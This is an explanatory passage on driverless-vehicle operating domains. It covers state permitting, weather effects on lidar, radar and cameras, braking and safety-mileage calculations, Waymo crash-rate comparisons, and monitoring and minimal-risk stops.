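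Aurora therefore set its own limits on rain, wind and darkness, and it could add night driving without asking the state for permission. Under California's present rules, the same change would require a permit amendment and 250,000 test miles.

Since 2026, Texas has required companies to obtain state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025. A company must declare, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails, and it must provide a plan for police and firefighters. The state can suspend or restrict the authorisation if the company's vehicles endanger the public. The state does not approve roads, hours and weather in advance, so an operator can still widen its domain on its own judgement.

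### Whether a regulator should approve the domain

Approval gives the company a duty that outsiders can check, which is one reason to want it. A California taxi company that sent driverless cars onto snow-covered streets would break the terms of its permit, whether or not anyone was hurt. If Aurora ran its Texas trucks on icy roads, against its published policy, the state would have to show that this was dangerous or broke some other law.

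Approval by condition also lets a regulator withdraw part of a permission. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from freeways but not from city streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the restriction lasts until the company corrects the problems. A regulator that could only suspend the whole permit might hesitate longer, because that would shut down a service many people use. This is a good argument for permits that can be partly withdrawn, but a weaker one for approving the domain in advance, because Texas can also restrict an authorisation without first having approved a list of conditions.

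The main complaint against prior approval is delay. The 266 days in Waymo's second case began after the DMV had finished reviewing the domain, so they are poor evidence against that review. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, judged that the CPUC had moved "fairly rapidly by state bureaucratic standards" in that case. The new testing minimums may prove a heavier burden, at least for trucks. A company whose trucks had learned to drive in rain would have to cover 250,000 miles before it could apply to use that ability, and the trucks would still have to wait out rain until the DMV decided.

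The other objection is that an approved domain may restrict very little. Waymo's broad California declaration does not exclude work zones, for example, so a Waymo car that drove into one on a freeway was still within its approved domain. The DMV had to rely on its power to act against a hazard. Only the map, the vehicle models and the rule on settled snow and ice set definite limits the DMV can enforce.

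If every enlargement of the approved domain takes months and thousands of test miles, a company has good reason to declare the widest domain it can at first and set tighter limits internally. A regulator could insist on measurable limits for rain, wind and visibility, but the company would then need an amendment each time its system improved. California already lets a company exceed its approved maximum speed by up to 15 mph without asking. A similar margin for weather would let a developer raise a rain limit in small steps while the regulator still had a number to enforce.

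## Why fewer conditions make driving easier to automate

Restricting a system to a few conditions gives the developer fewer situations to test and reduces the mileage needed to show that the system is safe. It can also keep the sensors in clear air and the tyres on dry roads. However, simple calculations tend to exaggerate these gains, and highways are harder to automate than they look.

### Fewer combinations

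Suppose a driving situation is described by ten attributes, such as road type, light, rainfall and traffic density, and each can take four values. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible situations. If the domain fixes five of the attributes at one value each, 4⁵ = 1,024 situations remain, about a thousandth of the original number.

Driving does not become a thousand times easier as a result. Many of the million combinations never occur, such as snow on a hot afternoon or a dry open road in a cloudburst. Developers also do not have to solve each remaining combination separately. A system that can recognise cyclists in the dark and steer on a wet road already has most of what it needs to handle a cyclist on a wet road in the dark.

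Suppose instead that failures arise only from particular pairs of conditions, such as low sun with a wet road. Ten attributes with four values each give 720 pairs of values to check. Fixing five attributes leaves 270, so the work falls by a factor of less than three. If failures need three conditions at once, the number to check falls from 7,680 to 1,650, a factor of less than five. The thousandfold saving would apply only if every combination were a problem unrelated to all the others.

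The calculation also assumes that the domain actually holds five attributes fixed. Choosing a route fixes the road type, but the weather can change during a trip. Koopman and Fratrik also worried about attributes that nobody thought to list, which a developer cannot fix. Other people's behaviour varies in all conditions too, and a driver may cut in without looking even in clear weather.

Restricting a vehicle's driving conditions saves the most development work when it makes a whole ability unnecessary. For example, a truck whose route avoids junctions with traffic lights doesn't need to read the lights or turn left there through gaps in oncoming traffic. Excluding one kind of junction can save more work than excluding several kinds of weather that the system would handle in much the same way.

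### What weather does to the sensors

Most driverless vehicles combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Fog interferes with lidar far more than with radar because lidar uses a much shorter wavelength. According to *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset for testing perception software, a 77 GHz automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, while fog droplets are 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre across. Radar waves are so much longer than the droplets that they pass through fog with almost no loss. Lidar light has a wavelength of about one thousandth of a millimetre, close to the size of the smallest droplets, so fog scatters it strongly.

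Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, estimated how far a test vehicle's two roof-mounted lidars could detect objects in heavy fog on a closed track. Fog reflects part of each laser pulse, and these reflections weaken with distance *r* in proportion to e^(−2β*r*), where β measures the density of the fog and the 2 accounts for the round trip. Reflections from within 3 m of the sensors gave a β of 0.21 to 0.22 per metre. Dividing 3.912 by β gives the visibility at the usual 5% threshold, here roughly 17 to 19 m. Over six runs, with a small statistical correction, the estimates came within 2 m on average of the distance at which the lidar first detected an object. The review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites a similar result, in which lidar returned no points beyond 20 m when visibility was 50 m.

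Rain impairs lidar less. In controlled experiments that the same review cites, heavy rain of 45 mm an hour cut the distance at which lidar could recognise objects by about 30% and the number of usable points by 45%. Rain most affects the detection of distant objects. Lidar's chance of detecting them in heavy rain falls below 50%, according to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, which adds that intense rain fills a radar's short range with false echoes.

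*Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) tested five car-detection programs, all trained on clear-weather data, on lidar recordings from winter roads in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Surprisingly, the programs detected cars more accurately as the snowfall got heavier. Falling flakes did interfere with detection, since filtering them out of the recordings raised the accuracy score by an average of 6.72%. But cars in heavier snowfall also returned more lidar points, which made them easier to find. Yang and Bos hypothesize that snow settling on a car adds surface and scatters light in all directions, whereas bare paint reflects much of it away from the sensor.

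The trend also appeared in a Canadian dataset, although filtering made almost no difference there. An earlier study that Yang and Bos cite reported drops in vehicle detection of up to 50% in heavy snow, but it pooled recordings from different lidars, so some of the drop may have come from differences in equipment. Neither result justifies deploying a driverless car in a blizzard. Yang and Bos tested only the detection of cars, because their recordings contained too few pedestrians or other road users, and a car that detects traffic perfectly can still skid and crash. Their result does show that the severity of the weather is a poor predictor of what a sensor will miss.

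Low sun mainly affects cameras. Eran Ofir, chief executive of the driving-software company Imagry, told Smart Cities Dive in 2025 that low winter sun can blind cameras, and that Waymo would encounter more of it as it moved north. Lidar can also perform worse when the sun is close to the target in its field of view.

Carrying several kinds of sensor helps a vehicle drive in bad weather, but its software must also detect which ones are unreliable. Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive that a vehicle with cameras, radar and lidar will generally have at least one sensor that can penetrate any weather. Radar often fills that role, but it gives a coarser picture than lidar. In the tests behind *RAF* (2026), a method for combining the three, ordinary detection programs performed worse with a completely obscured camera image added to lidar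 and radar data than without the camera. *RAF* gives less weight to unreliable parts of the image, and it came close to the performance without a camera. A developer that keeps its vehicles out of weather that obscures sensors can postpone solving this problem.

Setting the weather limit is hard. Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office ran radars, lidars and cameras outdoors from January 2022 to March 2024, aiming them at fixed targets up to 250 m away while instruments measured the weather. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, found that performance fell in several cases as rain got heavier or visibility got worse. But water on the sensor windows and targets also affected the readings, and the uncertainties were large. They concluded that it is problematic to name a rainfall or visibility figure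 at which a sensor stops being trustworthy. A sensor with a wet window may still perform poorly after the rain has dropped below the limit, so a cautious developer has to set the limit well below the level at which sensors usually fail.

### Braking distance

A vehicle travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of at least

*d* = *v*² / (2μ*g*)

to brake to a stop, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road and *g* is 9.81 m/s². The formula sets the vehicle's kinetic energy, ½*mv*², equal to the energy that friction can absorb over the distance, μ*mgd*. The mass *m* cancels out.

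| Road surface | μ | Braking distance from 25 mph | Braking distance from 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 9 m | 61 m |
| Wet | 0.4 | 16 m | 108 m |
| Ice | 0.1 | 64 m | 430 m |

These distances leave out reaction time. At 65 mph a vehicle travels 29 m per second, so a one-second delay before the brakes take hold raises the wet-road figure to 137 m. A loaded truck usually needs more distance than the formula gives, because its tyres grip less well than a car's and its air brakes respond after a short delay.

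To avoid hitting a stationary object, a vehicle has to detect it from farther away than its total stopping distance. According to Aurora's *The road never sleeps* (2025), the company's lidar can detect objects more than 450 m away, nearly twice as far as conventional lidar, which puts the conventional range at somewhat more than 225 m. Both ranges are ample on a dry road. On ice at 65 mph, however, braking alone takes about 430 m, or about twice the conventional range. Even Aurora's lidar leaves only 20 m, or 0.7 seconds, to detect the object, decide to brake and apply the brakes.

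Bad weather often both reduces how far a vehicle can see and increases its stopping distance. If heavy rain cut a 225 m range by 30%, the vehicle would see about 158 m ahead and need 137 m to stop. Assuming a one-second delay and the 18 m range Lee measured in heavy fog, it could drive no faster than about 19 mph on a wet road and still stop in time.

A vehicle can sometimes slow down instead of staying off the road. At about 25 mph, it can stop on ice within 61 m, the same distance it needs on a dry road at 65 mph. Other drivers would probably accept that speed on a city street, but a truck going that slowly on an interstate obstructs the traffic behind it. Better software cannot make the road less slippery, though it can react faster and choose a lower speed earlier.

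The vehicle also has to estimate how slippery the road is before it brakes. A thin layer of ice can look like a wet patch. Snow comes in many forms, and Bauchwitz said that Waymo has to learn how each one changes the car's response to steering and braking. To extend its system to snow, Waymo tested in upstate New York, Michigan and the Sierra Nevada in the winter before it announced its move into colder cities. A company spokesperson said in 2025 that Waymo would pause service in snow that its technology could not handle. Excluding snow and ice lets a developer rely on short braking distances and fairly predictable grip, if the forecast is right.

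### How many miles prove that a system is safe

Even a system that drives very well has to build up a long record before anyone can show it from mileage alone, because serious crashes are rare. Suppose that crashes of some kind happen at an average rate of *r* per mile, independently of one another. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). If *n* miles have passed with no crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *r* at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

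e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

A clean record of one million miles, for example, shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about three per million miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Real fleets will have some deaths, and estimating a rate close to the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously.

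Waymo is now close to the mileage that looked impossible in 2016. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company still publishes no separate result for fatal crashes because it considers that mileage too low for a statistically significant one.

Showing that a fleet is safe in each condition separately takes many more miles. Suppose that fog makes up 5% of a fleet's miles. After 275 million miles without a death, the fleet has driven only 13.75 million miles in fog, and the upper bound on its death rate in fog is about 22 per 100 million miles, twenty times the human average across all conditions. To get the same bound in fog as it has overall, the fleet needs 275 million foggy miles, which means driving 5.5 billion miles in total. At two million miles a week, that would take about 53 years. Rarer conditions require even more driving. At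 the British test site, visibility fell below 1,000 m for 206 hours in just over two years, or about 1% of the time. At a 1% share, the total would be 27.5 billion miles.

A developer can collect test miles in fog sooner by sending vehicles to foggy places on foggy days, but it still needs those miles unless it excludes fog from the domain. Avoiding this testing is the clearest advantage of a narrow domain, and the advantage grows as the excluded condition gets rarer.

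Having fewer conditions helps only if someone requires a separate bound on the death rate in each one. A developer that only wants to bound its overall death rate can count all its miles together, including those driven in fog. But many easy miles can then mask a serious weakness in a rare condition.

A narrow domain can also increase the miles needed to show that a vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers, if people already drive more safely in those conditions. Kalra and Paddock used the death rate for all American roads because they had in mind vehicles that could drive anywhere, and they noted that restricted systems would need other benchmarks. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, a Waymo study (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), gives 2023 death rates of 0.59 per 100 million miles on freeways and 1.60 on other roads. Showing that a vehicle matches human drivers would therefore take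 about 508 million miles without a death on freeways, compared with 187 million on other roads.

The calculation assumes that nothing important changes while the miles accumulate. In a mailing-list discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out that both the system and the way people use it have to stay the same. Developers update their software often, so old miles lose some of their value as evidence. A new city or type of weather has the same effect. If a truck keeps driving one route in similar conditions, its earlier miles keep more of their value.

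No developer drives hundreds of millions of miles before launching. Even if a taxi company completes the 50,000 driverless test miles California requires without an injury crash, the upper bound on its injury crash rate is 60 per million miles, around sixteen times the human rate on surface streets in Waymo's cities. The remaining evidence of safety has to come from the safety case, which relies partly on simulation.

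A small domain also lets the developer study the crashes that have happened within it. Before it ran driverless trucks at night, Aurora recreated collisions involving human-driven heavy trucks on its Dallas–Houston route and simulated what its system would have done, with many variations in speed and distance. It had also hauled more than 3,000 loads at night with people on board since the start of 2023, covering 700,000 miles. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its system avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other vehicle. Such tests can cover rare events cheaply, but their results depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

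### Why highways look easy

Freeways have ramps instead of junctions, so no traffic crosses the vehicle's path. Barriers usually separate the two directions, and pedestrians and cyclists seldom appear. In the five urban areas that Scanlon and colleagues examined, human drivers had 1.7 to 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways.

Waymo nevertheless started with city streets. It opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Freeway rides for the public began in November 2025, after more than a year of rides for employees and their guests. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeways "very easy to learn but very hard to master" without a human as backup,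 in Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025).

Speed explains much of the difficulty. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 65 mph needs nearly seven times as much road to brake to a stop as one at 25 mph. It has to detect a stopped car or a ladder in the road from much farther away, where the object fills less of the camera image and returns fewer lidar points. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* adds that the system must plan farther ahead and react faster. Mistakes also do more harm at high speed. Scanlon and colleagues put the probability of serious injury at over 75% for a pedestrian struck by a vehicle travelling faster than 60 mph.

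Faults are also harder to handle on a freeway. On most city streets, a driverless car that cannot determine how to proceed can slow to walking pace or pull up by the kerb. A freeway may have no shoulder, or the shoulder may be blocked, and a car that stops in a live lane may be hit if a driver behind doesn't notice it. The minimal risk condition for a system with nobody on board can therefore be dangerous on a freeway.

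Difficult events are rare, so a company needs a long time to encounter enough of them. In the areas Scanlon and colleagues studied, pedestrians are involved in 1% or less of police-recorded freeway crashes but 9 to 21% of fatal ones. Wrong-way vehicles account for a further 5 to 11% of fatal crashes. A company could drive tens of millions of freeway miles without hitting a pedestrian and still know little about how its cars respond to one. Waymo supplemented its road miles with closed courses and simulation, including invented scenarios in which it varied the behaviour of other vehicles.

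The order in which Waymo launched its services is only moderate evidence that freeways are harder than streets. Every taxi trip begins and ends on a street, so a taxi company has to master streets first regardless of their difficulty, while Aurora could place its terminals close to a highway and start there. But permission was probably not the main obstacle in California, since the state's utilities commission approved Waymo's freeway driving in March 2024, about twenty months before the public could use it. Mykel Kochenderfer, who directs an artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford, suggested in IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* that an early accident could set back the deployment of such systems considerably, which is another reason for patience.

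A highway domain requires fewer abilities than a city domain, but each must work at long range and almost never fail. Fair-weather highways are a sensible starting point for a company with very good long-range sensors and a route with places to stop. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026, which followed failures in work zones, shows that a highway's simple layout may not last for a whole trip.

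### Crash records and the human comparison

The best evidence on a restricted driverless service comes from Waymo's taxis. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo counted 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% below the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that caused a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

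*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the independent study behind the IIHS announcement, also supports this. It covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report far more minor contacts than people do, so the study used crash narratives to select only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers and had 81% fewer injury crashes. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often, which suggests that many of the remaining rear-end crashes start with the human driver behind.

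The two studies handle unreported crashes differently, which makes their agreement on injuries more convincing. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, its reduction would still be large, at about 74%. The IIHS results vary by city, with a 76% reduction in all police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, a 35% reduction in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small.

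Both comparisons would mean little if the human drivers had faced different roads. By Waymo's figures, human injury-crash rates on surface streets range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would show a 66% lower injury-crash rate, while comparing them with San Francisco drivers shows a 90% lower rate. Waymo also adjusts the human rate within each city to reflect the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.

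Comparing a system with human drivers on a different type of road can reverse the conclusion about its safety. A system with 0.8 deaths per 100 million freeway miles would have half the death rate of human drivers on surface streets (1.60), but a rate about a third higher than that of human drivers on freeways (0.59). A mismatch can also make a system look less safe than it is. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted as a limit of the IIHS study that Waymo's cars did not use freeways in the years studied, although 22% of the human drivers' police-reported crashes happened there. If the human figures include freeway miles, those miles lower the human crash rate, and the study probably understates Waymo's advantage on the streets it did use.

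The newspaper also said that driverless cars often travel empty, which could bias the comparison because they have fewer people in them to injure. Waymo answered that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, so empty seats cannot explain most of the difference.

Weather is much harder to match than roads. States publish annual averages of the miles people drive, but don't separate out miles driven in rain or at night, so nobody can calculate a reliable human crash rate for dry afternoons. This gap is tolerable for Waymo because its cars drive at all hours and in rain, and the cities compared get little snow. But Waymo can restrict its cars during a storm while other drivers stay on the road, which would make its cars look somewhat safer than they are.

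For a truck that drives only in good weather, the missing data could reverse the conclusion about whether it is safer than human drivers. Suppose that human drivers crash once per million miles on dry roads and three times per million in rain, and that a tenth of their miles are in rain. Their average is 1.2 crashes per million miles. A truck that drives only on dry roads and crashes 1.1 times per million miles would appear 8% safer than human drivers, but its crash rate would be 10% higher than theirs on dry roads. Freight also has to move on rainy days, and if human drivers haul it, the risk of those miles remains but doesn't appear in the driverless truck's record.

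Waymo's results so far concern surface streets. It has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, although one for minor crashes may be possible soon. Scanlon and colleagues calculated that a system with 75% fewer crashes than human drivers would need 1.8 to 6.5 million freeway miles, depending on the city, to show an improvement in police-reported crashes, and 0.7 to 1.9 billion to show one in fatal crashes. Fatal freeway crashes involve far more pedestrians and wrong-way vehicles than minor ones, so a good early result on minor crashes would leave the risk of death largely unknown.

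## How a vehicle recognises the edge of its domain and stops

A safety record from easy conditions is relevant only while the vehicle stays in them. Suppose the imaginary sunny-highway truck is due to haul a trailer 240 miles between its terminals on a day of scattered showers. The operator first has to decide whether to send it. During the trip, the truck's software compares the conditions with the truck's limits and estimates whether it is about to cross one. If so, the truck has to change route, slow down or stop.

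*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out a safety argument for driverless trucks running between hubs. It treats some exits from the domain as inevitable on open roads, even though operators try to prevent them. The argument depends on the truck measuring the conditions correctly, recognising from the measurements that it has left its domain, and then carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre, the driving that brings it to a minimal risk condition. If each step works 99% of the time and the failures are independent, the truck responds properly to about 97 of every 100 exits.

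### The decision to dispatch

Before a trip, the operator checks the map, the forecast and any fleet-wide rules, then releases the truck, delays it or cancels the trip. Aurora's software blocks driverless operation outside the domain and restricts routes by road speed, road type and traffic-control devices. When a truck encounters an unexpected lane closure, Aurora can add it to the map that all its trucks use, but the first truck to reach the closure has to detect it itself.

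Weather rules can cover a whole region. In May 2026 Waymo paused its service in Texas because forecasters expected severe storms, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). A rule like this works even if the cars cannot recognise the hazard, but it idles cars in neighbourhoods that stay dry.

Forecasts can miss local weather. That same week, a downpour in Atlanta trapped an empty Waymo car in floodwater before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert. *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* (FOX 5 Atlanta) reports that Waymo's internal triggers had not taken effect either. *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) includes the company's statement that the alerts are just one input to its weather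 monitoring. Another is the fleet itself. Waymo (2022) described mapping local weather with its cars' sensors, which can detect drizzle that the weather service's radar misses. But cars measure rain only where they are driving, and in a sudden storm the first car to reach a flooded street may get stuck there.

### Choosing a threshold

Forecasts give probabilities, so the operator needs a threshold for cancelling. In an example with invented figures, the truck company plans 1,000 trips. The forecast chance of rain on the route is 1% for 600 of them, 10% for 250, 40% for 100 and 80% for 50. If the forecasts are well calibrated, 6, 25, 40 and 40 of these trips meet rain, for a total of 111. Cancelling a trip that would have stayed dry is a false alarm and loses $500 of profit. Dispatching a truck that then meets rain is a miss, and the truck has to stop on the way and wait for recovery.

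| Cancel if the chance of rain is at least | False alarms | Misses | Total cost at $3,000 per miss | Total cost at $10,000 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 295 | 6 | $165,500 | $207,500 |
| 40% | 70 | 31 | $128,000 | $345,000 |
| 80% | 10 | 71 | $218,000 | $715,000 |

The middle rule is cheapest when a miss costs $3,000, and the most cautious rule is cheapest when it costs $10,000. In general, if a false alarm costs *F* and a miss costs *M*, the operator should cancel when the probability of rain exceeds

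*p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

This gives a threshold of about 14% for the cheaper miss and 5% for the more expensive one. If the truck might fail to notice the rain, or might find nowhere safe to stop, *M* has to include the expected cost of a crash, and the threshold falls further. A truck that detects rain reliably and has good stopping places along its route can therefore leave on more of the days when rain is possible.

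Waymo's service in Atlanta stayed closed for a week after the flood. The company said that only one car had needed recovery and that a "handful" of others had been held up temporarily, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). It is hard to judge whether a week was too long, because even if a company checks afterwards whether it rained, it cannot observe how its parked cars would have coped.

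### Monitoring on the road

Once the truck is moving, its software monitors rain, visibility, light, wind and the state of the sensors. It then classifies the truck as inside or outside its domain, or calculates how close the truck is to the edge.

Aurora's system constantly assesses the range and quality of its sensor signals. When rain or dust fouls a lens, nozzles clean it with air and washer fluid, and the truck pulls over if that isn't enough. Checking the signal directly partly avoids the need to choose a rainfall limit, which was difficult in the British weather tests. It also detects the effects of road spray, which a rain gauge or forecast would miss. On an empty road, however, a lack of distant lidar returns may mean either that there is fog or that there is nothing to reflect the light.

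Signal quality does not directly measure friction. A truck cruising at a steady speed uses little of the available grip, so it can run as smoothly on ice as on dry asphalt until it has to brake or turn. Software can estimate grip from wheel slip, but only when the tyres are pushed hard enough to slip. Before that, it must rely on indirect signs such as the temperature, the look of the surface or reports from vehicles ahead. A rule that stops the truck whenever the road is damp and near freezing would catch most ice, but it would also cause many stops on roads that are merely wet.

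Aurora also uses triggers to detect conditions that are outside the domain but not covered by a specific written restriction. A remote specialist may review the situation, often while the truck is already heading for a minimal risk condition.

Some monitors check the written conditions, and others check whether incoming data resemble the model's training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the two kinds do not always set the same boundary. A newly resurfaced road in bright sun may be inside the truck's written domain but look unlike its training images. Light drizzle may look familiar but exceed the rainfall limit. A developer that uses only one kind of monitor will miss some cases that the other would detect.

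Christensen and colleagues tested how well their data-derived score reproduces a known domain, using two collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. They set the threshold so that the score should wrongly exclude 10% of acceptable conditions. More than 99% of the test conditions it accepted were inside the domain, but it accepted only 59% of the acceptable conditions for one system and 46% for the other. The 10% figure holds only for conditions distributed like the records, and the aircraft had never visited large parts of the domain. A truck with such a monitor would seldom drive where it shouldn't, but it would often stop needlessly in acceptable conditions that were missing from its records.

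The researchers also removed one region from the domain and tested points inside it. The monitor wrongly accepted 4.2% of them when it had no examples of forbidden conditions, and 0.55% once it had examples from that region. This improvement requires the developer to know in advance which conditions to forbid.

### Vision-language models as monitors

Training a separate detector for every item in a long taxonomy is expensive. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, might recognise the items without special training. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested this with 232 concepts, including weather, road markings, signs, and worn or obscured signs. They chose ten photographs for each concept and measured recall, the share of cases in which a model named the right concept.

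The wording of the request strongly affected recall. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a recall of 0.40 when it received one long list of concepts, and 0.73 when the researchers split the task among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for road markings, and gave each a series of reasoning steps. Recall fell to 0.22 when the model had to classify the street first and then choose from a shorter list, because an early mistake ruled out the right answer.

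With the best instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.73 overall, GPT-4o 0.72, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 0.67 and the smaller open model Molmo-72B 0.45. Llama scored highest on weather, at 0.77, so it may be a better choice than Gemini for a truck whose limits are mostly about weather.

These photographs had only one label each, so the researchers could not use them to count false alarms. They instead used Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes with coarser and more common categories. Gemini found 97.7% of the labelled objects in these scenes, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92.2%, with 18% of its detections wrong. Ünal and colleagues point out that a false alarm could make a vehicle stop needlessly in dense traffic, which is dangerous.

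They conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a model to be the only on-board monitor, but useful for offline work such as auditing a route before deployment, where people can correct the errors. The best method also needed five queries and more than 24,000 tokens of instructions per image, which would be slow and costly in a moving vehicle. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. But the photographs were mostly taken in daylight and chosen to show each concept clearly, so the test was probably easier than recognising the same concepts on a highway on a wet night.

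Even a small error rate adds up over a trip. Suppose the truck's monitor makes one decision a minute for four hours and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one needless stop is 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 21%. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most random errors, but a dirty lens can produce the same error minute after minute. It would also delay the response to a genuine alarm. At 65 mph, the truck would drive more than two miles in the rain between the first alarm and the third.

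### Predicting that a limit will be crossed

To reach safe parking before rain arrives, the truck needs advance warning. Even the 450 m range of Aurora's lidar gives a truck at 65 mph only about 15 seconds. If the exits with safe parking are five miles apart, the truck may need 4.6 minutes to reach one. A shower approaching at 30 mph closes on the truck at 95 mph, so the operator has to detect it at least 7.3 miles away. The truck's own sensors cannot detect rain at that distance, so the warning has to come from weather radar or from vehicles further along the road.

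A prediction can fail if the shower changes course or forms directly overhead, or if the truck loses its data connection. A rule for old data addresses the last case. For example, the truck could take the next exit once its weather information is ten minutes out of date. This again causes some needless stops but reduces misses.

A graded warning allows a milder response than stopping. Christensen and colleagues suggest warning zones in which a vehicle reduces its functions or alerts an operator as the score falls. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews similar work, in which monitors detect an approaching limit and change the vehicle's behaviour before normal driving becomes unsafe. The imaginary truck's lower speed limit in haze works the same way.

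### Slowing, pulling over and stopping

Besides slowing down or pulling over, a taxi may be able to drive around a flooded or closed street. The hypothetical truck has only one approved highway, so it can reroute only by exiting early, and only if the exit leads somewhere it is allowed to go.

A vehicle needs a suitable place to pull over, and the conditions that make it leave the road may also have made that place unusable. During the Atlanta flood, one rider told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that her Waymo tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park.

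If there is no refuge, the vehicle may have to stop in its lane. This is more dangerous on highways, which Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, attribute mainly to the difference in speed between the stopped vehicle and the traffic. On a wet road, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 33 m to stop from 25 mph and 151 m from 65 mph. Drivers on city streets are also used to stopped vehicles, such as delivery vans, and can often steer around one at low speed.

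Stopping in lane is tolerable on a slow street only if the vehicle minimises the risk by taking account of what is around it, including the traffic behind. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, recall their earlier simulations of a vehicle braking in a straight line on an urban road with a car following. They judged this unsafe under their assumptions about braking force and reaction times.

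Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre in privately owned cars, including flash ice, local fog banks, heavy rain and roadworks. Once the vehicle has stopped, EU rules allow it to resume driving only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause has gone. An ISO standard always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes.

On a highway, a stopped car faces some risk whether it stays put or moves. If it is in a live lane, it should try to reach the shoulder, but a faulty car may swerve into the next lane, and drivers who have been passing a stationary car may not expect it to move. A car that stopped on the shoulder for rain may be fit to drive again when the rain ends, but it would have to accelerate from a standstill into fast traffic, so an operator might reasonably leave it there. In 2025, Aurora's trucks that pulled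 off the road for sudden rain waited there "to be rescued", according to *Aurora's autonomous trucks are now driving at night*.

Kröger and Brettin suggest excluding roads where the only available stop would be unacceptable, even if the system can drive them. For the imaginary truck, this would rule out any long stretch without a usable shoulder. They based their conclusions on scenarios they reasoned through with small groups of experts, and did not measure the risks. But the suggestion fits Level 4, which leaves every such stop to the system.

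### Remote assistance and remote driving

The person who helps a stopped vehicle usually provides remote assistance, which leaves the driving to the automated system. In remote driving, by contrast, the human steers, brakes and accelerates in real time.

Aurora (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff cannot drive its trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said its staff can suggest or approve driving choices beyond the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but the vehicle must still validate them. Waymo's staff also advise cars on request. Some in the US can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, though they had never done so outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance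 workers in US robotaxi operations*. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

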